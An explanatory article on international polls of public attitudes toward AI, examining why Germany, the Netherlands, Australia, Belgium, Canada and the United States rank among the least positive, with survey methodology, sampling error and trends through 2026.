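# Public optimism about AI across countries, and why some Western publics are among the least positive

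## Where does the claim about these six countries come from?

Pollsters who have asked the same questions in many countries since 2022 have mostly found more enthusiasm for artificial intelligence (AI) products in Asia and Latin America than in North America and much of Europe. In one poll, 78% of people in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 32% in Canada.

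The list of six countries comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an edition of the yearly compendium of statistics published by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The report names Germany, the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Canada and the United States among the developed Western nations that were least positive about AI products in 2022. It adds that opinion had since become more positive in all six.

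The figures come from Ipsos, a French market research company, not from a poll by Stanford HAI. They first appeared two years earlier in *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* (2022), an Ipsos press release about a survey for the World Economic Forum. Nine days later, Ipsos's Canadian office made the point about Canada in the headline of *Canadians Among Least Likely to Believe Artificial Intelligence Will Make Their Lives* (2022). Stanford HAI used the data twice. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) singled out France and Canada as the most negative countries, and the list of six first appeared in the following edition.

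The "2022" in the claim is the year of publication. Ipsos interviewed people between 19 November and 3 December 2021, so the low scores reflect opinion about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ipsos also found that people under 35 were the most positive age group, with 57% seeing more benefits than drawbacks. A copying error turned that figure into 47% in the 2023 AI Index, and the researchers therefore wrote that young people were less positive than people aged 35 to 49. The original Ipsos results are a safer source for anything more detailed than the broad pattern.

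### How the poll works

The survey was the first in a yearly series, the Ipsos AI Monitor, which still supplies much of the cross-country data in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Ipsos ran it as part of Global Advisor, a monthly online survey in which clients buy space for their own questions (Ipsos, *Global Advisor's Monthly Syndicate Service*, 2022).

For the 2022 results, Ipsos interviewed 19,504 people in 28 countries. The sample was about 1,000 in each of eleven countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany and the United States, and 500 in each of the other seventeen, including Belgium and the Netherlands. Respondents were aged 18 to 74 in the United States, Canada, Malaysia, South Africa and Turkey, and 16 to 74 in most other places. Excluding people over 74 probably makes the results slightly more positive, since respondents aged 50 to 74 were less positive than young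 people.

The respondents came mainly from online panels, which are standing pools that anyone can join to take surveys, generally for some reward. Ipsos (2022) reported that 60% of its panel members in Canada came through social media, compared with 46% in the United States and 38% in its European panels. Another 51% in the United States came through media agencies and affiliate networks (websites that pass on sign-ups), while about a quarter in the European panels were referred or found the panels themselves.

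Ipsos then chooses respondents to match census targets and afterwards weights their answers, counting some people as more than one person and others as less. If graduates make up 20% of a country's adults but 30% of the people who answered, each graduate counts as two-thirds of a person and everyone else counts as slightly more than one. Weighting corrects the balance between groups that the pollster knows about, but it doesn't correct for a trait missing from the census, such as a liking for new gadgets.

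Ipsos considers its samples in all six countries representative of adults under 75. It does not claim this for twelve of the other countries, including China, India and Saudi Arabia, where the people it surveyed were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population.

All respondents saw the same short introduction, which defined AI as computers and robots doing things that traditionally require human intelligence. They then agreed or disagreed with eight statements. The AI Index claim is based on the statement that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks", referred to below as the benefits question. Each country's published score is the percentage of respondents who agreed.

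Ipsos also gives an average for all the countries, which is 52% on this question. Every country counts equally, so Belgium affects the average as much as India, which has more than a hundred times as many people. The average therefore doesn't measure the share of people worldwide who hold this opinion.

### The 2022 ranking

The full list is in Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022). These are the ten lowest countries and the three highest.

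| Country | Agreed with the benefits question | People interviewed | On the AI Index's list of six? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 31% | about 1,000 | No |
| Canada | 32% | about 1,000 | Yes |
| Netherlands | 33% | 500 | Yes |
| United States | 35% | about 1,000 | Yes |
| Germany | 37% | about 1,000 | Yes |
| Australia | 37% | about 1,000 | Yes |
| Great Britain | 38% | about 1,000 | No |
| Belgium | 38% | 500 | Yes |
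| Sweden | 40% | 500 | No |
| Japan | 42% | about 1,000 | No |
| *Average of 28 countries* | *52%* | | |
| India | 71% | 500 | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 76% | 500 | No |
| China | 78% | about 1,000 | No |

The AI Index is right that all six countries are near the bottom, but its list omits France, the lowest of all, and Great Britain, which tied with Belgium. It introduces the six with "including", so it doesn't present them as a complete list, and it gives no rule for choosing them. Its next point is about later improvement in opinion, but choosing countries on that basis would not explain leaving out France and Great Britain, where opinion also improved by Stanford HAI's own figures.

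The six countries are therefore best seen as examples from a looser group of unenthusiastic, mostly Western countries. "Western" is only a rough label for that group. Spain, at 53%, was just above the average and Italy, at 50%, just below it, while Japan scored about as low as the northern European countries. Ipsos instead divided countries into high-income and emerging. Japan fits that division, but South Korea, which is high-income and scored 62%, does not.

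### What the benefits question measures

People answering the benefits question give an overall judgment of products and services. The question doesn't specify which products, or whether the benefits should go to them personally or to society. It also doesn't cover AI research, how strictly governments should regulate AI, or dangers that more powerful systems might pose decades from now. A person who is happy with a translation app but terrified of superintelligent machines could reasonably agree with the statement, and so could someone who wants much tougher laws.

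Disagreement is also hard to interpret. When 35% of Americans agree, the other 65% do not necessarily think AI does more harm than good, because people who think the good and the bad roughly cancel out would not agree either. The 2024 AI Index described the later rise in agreement as more people "acknowledging the benefits of AI", which is too loose because someone can acknowledge many benefits and still think the drawbacks are as big.

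Many people in the six countries seem to have been in roughly that position. Ipsos also asked whether AI products "make my life easier", and in all six, more people agreed with that than with the statement about benefits. The difference was 6 points in the United States and 14 in the Netherlands, where 47% said AI made their lives easier and 33% saw more benefits than drawbacks.

A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that people are anxious about AI. Ipsos measured nervousness with a separate statement, that AI products "make me nervous". Americans and Australians were more likely than most to agree (52% and 51%), but so were Indians (53%) and Saudis (51%), who were among the most positive in the survey. The French were the least positive and not especially nervous, at 32%. In 2023 Ipsos added a statement about excitement, which is also separate from the one about nervousness, so one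 person can agree with both.

The order of countries also changes with the question. In the same survey, Ipsos asked whether AI would make things better or worse for people and their families in thirteen areas of life, from shopping to legal rights, and averaged the results. Belgium and Canada came last, at 41% and 42%. Turkey came third from last, although 60% of respondents there had agreed with the benefits question. Germany was level with Italy and Russia at 52%. Answers also varied widely between areas of life. For example, 72% of Americans expected AI to improve things at home, but 16% expected it to improve their freedom and legal rights. Canada and Belgium look unenthusiastic on both measures, while Germany's place near the bottom depends more on the question.

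### How precise the numbers are

A poll of 1,000 people will miss the true national figure by some amount because of who happened to be in it, which is called sampling error. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, gives an example. If a poll has a margin of error of 3 points and 58% of respondents approve of their governor, the true figure probably lies between 55% and 61%. Ranges calculated this way contain the true figure about 95 times in 100.

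Small gaps therefore cannot establish a rank order. AAPOR gives the example of the 2016 US presidential campaign, when television networks used polling averages to decide which Republican candidates could join their main debates, although some candidates' averages differed by only tenths of a point, far less than the margin of error.

The bottom of the Ipsos table has a milder form of the same problem. Ipsos puts the uncertainty at 3.5 points either way for a sample of 1,000 and about 5 points for a sample of 500. With 5 points of uncertainty, the Dutch 33% could be anything from 28% to 38%, a range that includes all eight of the lowest countries. The uncertainty is larger when comparing two countries, because both figures are uncertain. For two samples of 500 it is about 7 points, so the 5-point gap between the Netherlands and Belgium could easily be luck. For two samples of 1,000 it is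 about 5 points, which is less than the 7-point gap between France and Great Britain. Canada's position below the United States means little, but sampling error cannot explain the gap of 40-odd points between either country and China.

Even this is generous, because a margin of sampling error strictly applies only to a probability sample, one drawn at random so that nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Picking 1,000 names at random from a complete register of a country's residents would produce one. The AI Monitor instead relies on online panels that anyone can join. People who never see the invitation have no chance of getting in, and nobody knows the chances of the rest. Ipsos also runs a separate, randomly recruited panel in some countries. According to Ipsos' *Knowledge Panel*, people cannot enrol themselves in it, and the company can supply internet access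 to those who have none.

For those, Ipsos reports a "credibility interval" instead of a margin of error. Both are written as plus-or-minus figures, but a credibility interval comes from a statistical model of how the people in the sample relate to the whole population. If the model is wrong, the interval is wrong too, and AAPOR warned in *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) that there is no easy way to check. The plus-or-minus figures are perhaps best treated as the minimum uncertainty.

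Ipsos plotted the share of people in each country who said they had a good understanding of AI against the share who trusted companies that use AI as much as other companies. The two tended to rise together, with a country-level correlation of about 0.59. Correlations range from -1 to 1. A value of 1 means that two national averages rise together in a straight line, 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship, and -1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Statistically, differences in claimed understanding account for about a third of the variation in trust between countries.

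A pattern among countries can disappear or even reverse among the people who live in them. In the same survey, people in high-income countries were generally less positive about AI products. But when Ipsos compared households within countries and averaged the results, 57% of people with high incomes agreed with the benefits question, against 50% of people with low incomes.

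## How have the six countries' answers changed since 2022?

Between the 2022 and 2025 editions of the AI Monitor, agreement with the benefits question rose in all six countries. In 2026 it fell in five of them, and in Germany the drop erased the entire gain from 2022 to 2025.

| Country | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 37% | 42% | 47% | 49% | 37% | −12 |
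| Canada | 32% | 38% | 40% | 40% | 34% | −6 |
| Netherlands | 33% | 43% | 36% | 43% | 38% | −5 |
| Australia | 37% | 40% | 44% | 47% | 43% | −4 |
| United States | 35% | 37% | 39% | 42% | 38% | −4 |
| Belgium | 38% | 39% | 38% | 41% | 41% | 0 |
| *Average of the six* | *35.3%* | *39.8%* | *40.7%* | *43.7%* | *38.5%* | *−5.2* |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Ipsos (2024), those for 2025 from Ipsos (2025), and those for 2026 from the fifth AI Monitor, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026).

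### The rise up to 2025

Stanford HAI reported growing Western optimism in three consecutive editions of the AI Index. The 2024 edition compared the first two columns of the table. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Capstick, 2025) described opinion as "warming, particularly in countries that were once the most skeptical", and found that agreement had risen in 18 of 26 countries since 2022. In its examples of sceptical countries, France and Great Britain replaced two of the original six, the Netherlands and Belgium, where agreement had risen least by then (3 points and zero, respectively).

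In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI extended the comparison to 2025 and reported gains of 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain. The French score rose from 31% to 41% by 2024 and stayed there in 2025. The British score rose from 38% to 46% in 2023, stayed there in 2024, and fell to 43% in 2025.

Ipsos' own figures support the claim that the sceptical countries warmed most. Between 2022 and 2025, agreement rose by an average of 8.3 points in the six countries, compared with 2.5 points in the 19 other countries that appear in both years' results. The gap between the two groups narrowed from about 19 points to about 14.

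The six countries' average was likely to rise a little even if opinions hadn't changed. Countries at the bottom of a poll often score low partly because of sampling error, so they tend to score slightly higher the next time. But the sampling error on the six-country average is less than 2 points either way, far too small to produce an 8-point rise.

The worldwide rise was more modest than the 2026 AI Index suggests. Stanford HAI gives the average for 2025 as 59%, up from 55% the year before, but Ipsos published an average of 56%. Stanford HAI notes that it also had figures for China, which Ipsos left out of its 2025 report. Including China can't explain the whole difference, because even if every respondent there had agreed, the average across all 31 countries would have been only about 57%.

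A bigger problem for anyone using the AI Index today is that each edition relies on the previous year's poll. The 2026 edition therefore reports interviews from March and April 2025, when agreement in the six countries was at its highest.

### How much of the 2026 fall could be chance?

Ipsos gives each year's figure an uncertainty of 3.5 points, so the uncertainty in the change between two years is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points, the same as for a difference between two countries. A country's score has to change by more than that before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

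Germany's fall of 12 points is more than double that threshold. Canada's fall of 6 just exceeds it, while the American and Australian falls of 4 do not. The Dutch fall of 5 would be borderline with samples of 1,000, but the threshold is about 7 if Ipsos still interviews only 500 people there. The Dutch score has also gone up 10, down 7, up 7 and down 5, which looks much like noise from a small sample, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from any single year.

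A fall that fails this test may still be real. Chance pushes some countries' figures up and others down, so its effects mostly cancel out in an average. Here the figures fell in five countries and rose in none, and the six-country average fell by 5.2 points. If Ipsos kept its sample sizes the same, chance would rarely move that average by more than 2 or 3 points in a year. The evidence that opinion worsened across the group is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one country except Germany.

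These calculations account only for random sampling error, not for any changes in how Ipsos polled, such as where it recruited panel members or which other clients' questions came before the ones on AI. Such a change could shift several countries' results at once. The estimate of the German fall comes from this series alone, and Pew Research Center's 25-country survey dates from 2025, too early to check it.

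On these figures, the 2026 fall reversed about three-fifths of the earlier rise. Germany is back at 37%. Canada, Belgium and the United States are 2 or 3 points above where they started, which is within the margin of error. Only Australia, up 6 points, is more positive than it was before ChatGPT by more than that margin.

### Nervousness and excitement

The largest change in the series came between the 2022 and 2023 polls, when the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose by 12 points on average. Ipsos recorded an increase in every country it polled both times. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two polls.

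| Country | Nervous, 2022 | Nervous, 2023 | Nervous, 2025 | Excited, 2023 | Excited, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 51% | 69% | 67% | 40% | 40% |
| United States | 52% | 63% | 64% | 36% | 38% |
| Canada | 49% | 63% | 64% | 37% | 31% |
| Netherlands | 36% | 50% | 52% | 42% | 39% |
| Belgium | 42% | 50% | 50% | 35% | 32% |
| Germany | 37% | 46% | 46% | 43% | 45% |

Nervousness also rose in other countries, by 20 points in France and 24 in Italy. Both rises were larger than Australia's, which was the largest of the six.

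More surprisingly, agreement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks also rose over the same 18 months. In the Netherlands, it rose by 10 points, while nervousness rose by 14. A plausible reason is that ChatGPT gave people their first direct experience of a capable AI system, and they found it both useful and unsettling. The timing fits, but two polls cannot isolate the effect of one product.

Ipsos (2024) suggested that worry might have peaked because people were getting used to AI, or that it might have leveled off before rising again as AI spread into schools and workplaces. By 2025, nervousness in each of the six countries was within 2 points of its 2023 level, so familiarity had not made people calmer.

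From 2023 to 2025 the benefits score rose by 7 points in both Germany and Australia, but excitement rose by only 2 points in Germany and not at all in Australia. The warming that Stanford HAI reported came mostly from people judging AI more useful. In Canada, excitement fell from 37% to 31% between 2024 and 2025, and the benefits score fell by the same amount a year later, so the 2026 drop was perhaps less sudden than it looks.

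For 2026, Ipsos reports that excitement and nervousness are nearly equal across its 32 countries, and that the same people often feel both. It also says attitudes "haven't shifted much" since the jump in 2023. That may describe the worldwide average reasonably well, but it doesn't fit the German answers to the benefits question.

### What better American polls found

The United States is the easiest of the six to check, because several organisations there repeat their questions to probability samples. The non-partisan Pew Research Center has the longest series. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. These are the shares who chose "more concerned than excited", from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

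| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Almost all of the rise among American adults as a whole came between 2022 and 2023, when Ipsos also recorded the jump in nervousness. The total on this question has hardly changed since then, either before or after 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a margin of error of 1.8 points for the 2026 poll, so a change of 2 points between two such polls could easily be chance.

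Although the total has stayed steady, concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 between 2024 and 2026 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 between 2023 and 2026. Young Americans used to be the least concerned age group by a wide margin, but they are now more concerned than people in their fifties. The share of under-30s who are more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%.

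The polling company Gallup, which runs a yearly survey with Bentley University, did find a reversal. In its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults who say AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The American answers to Ipsos followed a similar pattern. Here too the change was largest among people under 30, of whom 47% now see more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

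Other pollsters have found shifts in the same direction. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March telephone poll in which more people than before expected AI to harm their daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) puts the figure at 55%, up 11 points since April 2025.

Pew's flat trend and Gallup's reversal are compatible because the surveys ask different questions. Pew asks how people feel, while Gallup and Quinnipiac ask them to weigh harm against good, which is closer to the benefits question. In the Ipsos figures up to 2025, nervousness likewise jumped once and then held steady, while judgments about benefits kept changing. Americans' feelings about AI seem to have settled in 2023, at least in aggregate, but their judgment of whether it is worth having worsened in 2026.

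That estimate may have stopped worsening during 2026. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from earlier in the year, found that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% expected a negative one. When Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked again in June and July, the figures were 18% and 39%.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys for Our World in Data, a research website based at Oxford. They are the Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac and Annenberg polls and one that Ipsos ran for ABC News and *The Washington Post* on its randomly recruited panel. In all five, negative views outnumbered positive ones. Roser left out every poll that relied on panels anyone can join, which would exclude the AI Monitor, so the five surveys independently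 support the finding that Americans are unenthusiastic, but they don't show how Americans compare with people elsewhere.

Roser's comparison also shows how much the answer options matter. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle answer, which 37% and 52% of people chose, respectively, and only 9% in each poll chose the positive one. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more good and more harm, and 34% chose more good. That is close to the 38% of Americans who agreed with the benefits question in 2026. The 9% and 38% figures may therefore reflect much the same public opinion.

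Pew's wording has changed too. Roser points out that Pew's 2021 question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. Pew treats the results as one trend, but comparisons with 2021, which show a rise, are slightly less exact than comparisons between later years.

### Why did opinion worsen in 2026?

Gallup found that the share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Quinnipiac reported that use of AI went up while opinion of it went down. These findings count against the idea that people disliked AI because they were unfamiliar with it, though nearly all the evidence on this question is American.

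There is more evidence of growing fear about jobs. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Pew Research Center found that the share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In both surveys, the share rose by 12 or 13 points among adults under 30, the group whose general opinion of AI also worsened most.

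Among older people, expectations of job losses and concern about AI didn't rise together. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans aged 50 to 64 who expected job losses rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, but the share who were more concerned than excited fell by 9 points. So expecting AI to destroy jobs doesn't reliably make a group more worried about AI overall. The prospect of job losses may matter more to people starting their careers than to those nearing the end of them.

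Distrust of business could have contributed, but probably not much. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among under-30s. Overall trust was still higher than in 2023, although the share who think AI does more harm than good had returned almost to its 2023 level.

Americans also have newer worries about AI's effects on the environment and school education. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October. More people than before expected AI to damage both over the next twenty years, with young adults driving the increase, and more thought AI was moving too fast. It is hard to tell whether such worries lowered people's overall opinion of AI, since people who have already soured on AI may give gloomier answers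 about everything connected with it. Surveying the same people over time could show whether worry about jobs or the environment came before the change in their overall opinion.

None of these surveys covered Germany, where the benefits score fell three times as far as it did in the United States.

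## Do other surveys put the same countries at the bottom?

Surveys by other organisations only partly match the Ipsos ranking. Canadians, Americans and Australians are also unenthusiastic about AI in those surveys, but Germany and the Netherlands rank differently depending on the question. Belgium is harder to rank because Pew's 2025 survey, the best check on the Ipsos figures, did not cover it.

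### Pew's random samples

In the first half of 2025, Pew Research Center put its American survey question about concern and excitement over AI to people in 25 countries (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*).

Pew used a probability sample in every country. Interviewers spoke to people by phone in 13 countries, including Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, and face to face in 10 others, including Brazil and India. In Australia and the United States, Pew used standing panels whose members had been recruited at random. The survey covered 28,333 adults outside the United States and 5,023 Americans.

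| Country | More concerned | Equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% |
| Netherlands | 34% | 48% | 16% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% |
| *Median of 25 countries* | *34%* | *42%* | *16%* |

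Three of the six countries are near the top for concern, and Canada has the smallest share of mainly excited people in the survey. The Netherlands is exactly in the middle on both measures. Germans are the seventh least concerned of the 25 publics, less concerned than people in Mexico, Indonesia or Kenya.

Only 17% of Germans were mainly excited, one point above the median, and more than half chose the middle answer. But based on this survey alone, there is no reason to count Germany among the countries most negative about AI, while Italy and Brazil might well be counted.

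The US and Australian figures for concern may be slightly inflated relative to the others, because most panel members answer on a screen and people are sometimes blunter that way than with an interviewer. This can't explain much, though, since Canadians answered by phone and were nearly as concerned.

In *Concern and excitement about AI*, a chapter of the same Pew study, Poushter and colleagues also report that, within countries, concern was consistently more common among older people, women, people with less education and people who spend less time online. In Greece, 20% of people who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of everyone else. An online poll that under-represents these groups will tend to make a country look keener on AI than it is.

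Pew has since surveyed 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern has grown in some places and is especially widespread in high-income countries.

### The Melbourne and KPMG survey

The largest recent academic survey gives a ranking much closer to Ipsos's. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund the work. The researchers drew about 1,000 respondents in each country from commercial online panels, choosing them to match the adult population by age, sex and region.

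The researchers asked how willing people were to trust AI, meaning to rely on its output or share information with it. They also asked how much people accepted its use, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how its benefits compared with its risks "for you personally".

| Country | Willing to trust AI | Average acceptance (1 to 5) | Benefits outweigh risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 32% | 2.9 | 37% |
| United States | 41% | 2.7 | 35% |
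| Belgium | 35% | 2.7 | 34% |
| Canada | 34% | 2.6 | 32% |
| Netherlands | 33% | 3.0 | 31% |
| Australia | 36% | 2.5 | 30% |
| *Nigeria (highest of the 47)* | *79%* | *3.9* | *74%* |

Australia came last of all 47 countries on benefits and risks. All six countries named in the AI Index scored below the overall figure of 42%, but so did many others. New Zealand scored 31%, Finland and Sweden 32%, and France and Ireland 33%. With samples of this size, most of the differences among the six could be due to chance.

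The order of the countries also changes from one column to the next. Germans and the Dutch were the least willing of the six to trust AI, yet they were the most accepting of its use. Americans were the most willing to trust it but no more accepting than Belgians. These answers can be consistent, since someone may think AI should be allowed in hospitals and offices and still double-check everything it produces.

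Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies were much more positive about AI than people in advanced ones. They used the International Monetary Fund's classification, which counts China, Poland and Hungary as emerging. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones, and 84% accepted its use at least moderately, compared with 65%. Half of people in emerging economies thought the benefits outweighed the risks. In advanced economies, 38% thought the benefits were greater, 37% thought the risks were, and 25% thought they balanced (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*).

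The gap between advanced and emerging economies is almost entirely in the benefits people expect. Across a list of possible harms, from hacking to job losses, 79% of people in advanced economies and 78% in emerging ones were at least moderately concerned. But 90% of people in emerging economies expected benefits, compared with 79% in advanced ones. On five-point scales, Americans and Brazilians were equally concerned about risks (3.4), but Brazilians expected far more benefits (3.9 compared with 3.1).

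### A different trend over time

The same countries are unenthusiastic in the Melbourne and Ipsos surveys, but the results conflict on whether those countries warmed to AI. The Melbourne researchers had already surveyed 17 of their 47 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, including five of the six unenthusiastic countries (all but Belgium). Average scores fell in all five on a seven-point scale, where higher scores mean that benefits outweigh risks by more.

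| Country | Late 2022 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Canada | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Germany | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Netherlands | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| United States | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Across the 17 countries, the share of people who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 50% to 41%. Agreement with the Ipsos statement about AI's benefits rose in all five of these countries between the 2022 and 2024 polls.

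Timing can't explain the whole conflict. Ipsos did the interviews for its 2022 poll a year before the first Melbourne survey, so opinion could have improved during 2022 and then worsened. But Ipsos recorded a further rise in four of the five countries from 2023 to 2025.

Wording is a more likely reason. Ipsos asks about "drawbacks", while the Melbourne researchers ask about "risks". A drawback is usually something wrong with a product now, such as a chatbot's mistakes, while a risk is something that might happen later. People could easily have found AI products more useful each year while becoming more worried about where the technology was heading. The Melbourne figures fit this fairly well. Expected benefits stayed about the same in most countries, but the share of people concerned about risks rose from 67% to 85% in the Netherlands and from 65% to 79% in Germany.

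Both surveys found that worry increased after ChatGPT's release. The claim that sceptical countries grew more positive depends more on the Ipsos question, and anyone repeating it should probably say so.

### Two other surveys by Ipsos

Ipsos also runs a yearly AI survey for Google, separate from the AI Monitor. *Google / Ipsos Multi-Country AI Survey 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) describes the latest wave, for which Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries in September and October 2025. In the United States, Ipsos used its randomly recruited panel. Elsewhere it used ordinary online panels and "river" sampling, in which people are invited to a survey while using other websites.

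Respondents had to choose one of four answers, none of them neutral: excited about AI's possibilities, mostly excited but somewhat concerned, mostly concerned but somewhat excited, or concerned about its risks. In the full results from Ipsos (2026), 33% of respondents in the United States and 34% in Canada chose one of the first two answers, the lowest shares of any country surveyed. France was next lowest at 43%, followed by Ireland and Japan at 44%. Australia, Belgium and Germany were each at 47%, below the average of 53%.

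Ipsos left the Netherlands out of this wave. In the previous wave, from autumn 2024, it found 46% of Dutch people on the excited side, the same share as in Belgium.

The American figure isn't quite comparable with the others because it came from a different panel. Among the six countries, Americans were the most willing to trust AI in the Melbourne survey, which used commercial panels in every country, but the least excited in this survey, which used a random sample only in the United States. This is only a hint that ordinary online panels overstate American enthusiasm, because the two surveys also asked different questions. Canada scored almost as low without a random sample.

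The Google survey also provides some evidence of the fall in German optimism that the AI Monitor recorded in 2026. Between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, the share of Germans on the excited side fell from 53% to 47%, while the Canadian share fell from 42% to 34%. The shares in Belgium and Australia barely changed. Ipsos puts the uncertainty for each country at 3.8 points, or 5.3 after allowing for weighting. Using the larger figure, a change has to exceed about 7.5 points to be distinguishable from chance, so Canada's 8-point fall is large enough but Germany's 6-point fall is not. If the German fall is real, it had probably started before the 2026 AI Monitor.

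The other Ipsos survey, carried out with Carleton University and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, covers 16 countries. *Ipsos Global Survey* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) shows that about half of the survey's respondents trust AI. The share is three-quarters in the Middle East and Africa but less than a third in North America and Western Europe. These regional figures support the broad contrast but are too coarse to rank the six countries.

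Hampson and colleagues also found that trust depended on what kind of AI people had in mind. About half had confidence in "narrow" systems such as translation tools and spam filters, but confidence dropped when the questions mentioned "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence". A country's score therefore depends partly on which kind people picture when a pollster just says "AI".

### Why do the rankings disagree?

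Countries that score higher on the Ipsos benefits question tend to show less concern in Pew's survey, but only loosely. Across the 20 countries in both polls in 2025, the correlation, calculated from the published figures, is about -0.4. Squaring that gives 0.16, so differences on one question account for only about a sixth of the differences on the other. This suggests that the polls don't all measure the same underlying attitude.

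Pew's middle answer is a large part of the reason. Ipsos finds that people are often both excited and nervous, and Pew lets them answer "equally concerned and excited." This was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries. Anyone who chooses it isn't counted in the "more concerned" figure, whichever way they lean.

In Germany, for example, agreement with the benefits question in 2025 was 7 points higher than in the United States (49% against 42%). The share of people who were mainly excited in Pew's survey was also 7 points higher in Germany, but the share who were mainly concerned was 21 points lower, because many more Germans chose the middle option. The Google survey had no middle option, and 53% of Germans chose the concerned side, compared with 66% of Americans. Germans still looked less worried, but the difference shrank to 13 points.

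The middle answer can also hide differences between countries. More than half of people in both Japan and South Korea told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited. When Ipsos made people choose for the Google survey, 65% of South Koreans leaned towards excitement, compared with 44% of Japanese people.

Concern and optimism are also partly separate. In Pew's survey, Brazil looks almost identical to the United States, with 48% mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited. In the Google survey, 61% of Brazilians were on the excited side, nearly twice the American share. The Melbourne results suggest that Brazilians worry about AI as much as Americans do but expect more from it, so the two countries look similar when people are asked about concern but not when they are asked about benefits.

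In a few countries, many people gave Pew no answer. The three Indian figures add up to 74%, so about a quarter of Indian respondents didn't choose any of the options. India had the second-lowest level of concern, but its share of mainly excited people was the same as the median. Its low concern score partly reflects people who gave no opinion, rather than optimism.

Two surveys published within a week of each other in September 2026 show how much the choice of question can matter. Pew reported growing concern, while *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern across the 37 countries Gallup had polled. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37, according to Semafor's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). In Pew's 2025 survey, mainly excited people outnumbered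 mainly concerned people in only two of 25 countries, Israel and South Korea. But Gallup also found high levels of worry in Western countries, so the two pollsters disagree far more about the state of world opinion than about who is most worried.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public views of AI and found that researchers often use terms like "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although the terms differ in meaning. Only about a tenth of the publications compared several countries.

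But wording is probably not the whole explanation. Across the 17 countries that appear in all three of the Pew, Melbourne and Google surveys, the share who said in the Melbourne survey that benefits outweigh risks has a correlation of about 0.8 with the share on the excited side in Google's. Each correlates at only about -0.6 with Pew's concern figure. The Melbourne question also had a middle answer, for people who thought benefits and risks were balanced, yet its results resemble Google's much more than Pew's. The Melbourne survey used online panels, as did Google's everywhere except the United States, so some of the disagreement with Pew may come from differences in who answered.

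### Which of the six are low on every measure?

The table gives each country's position in four rankings, counting from the least positive. An equals sign means a tie.

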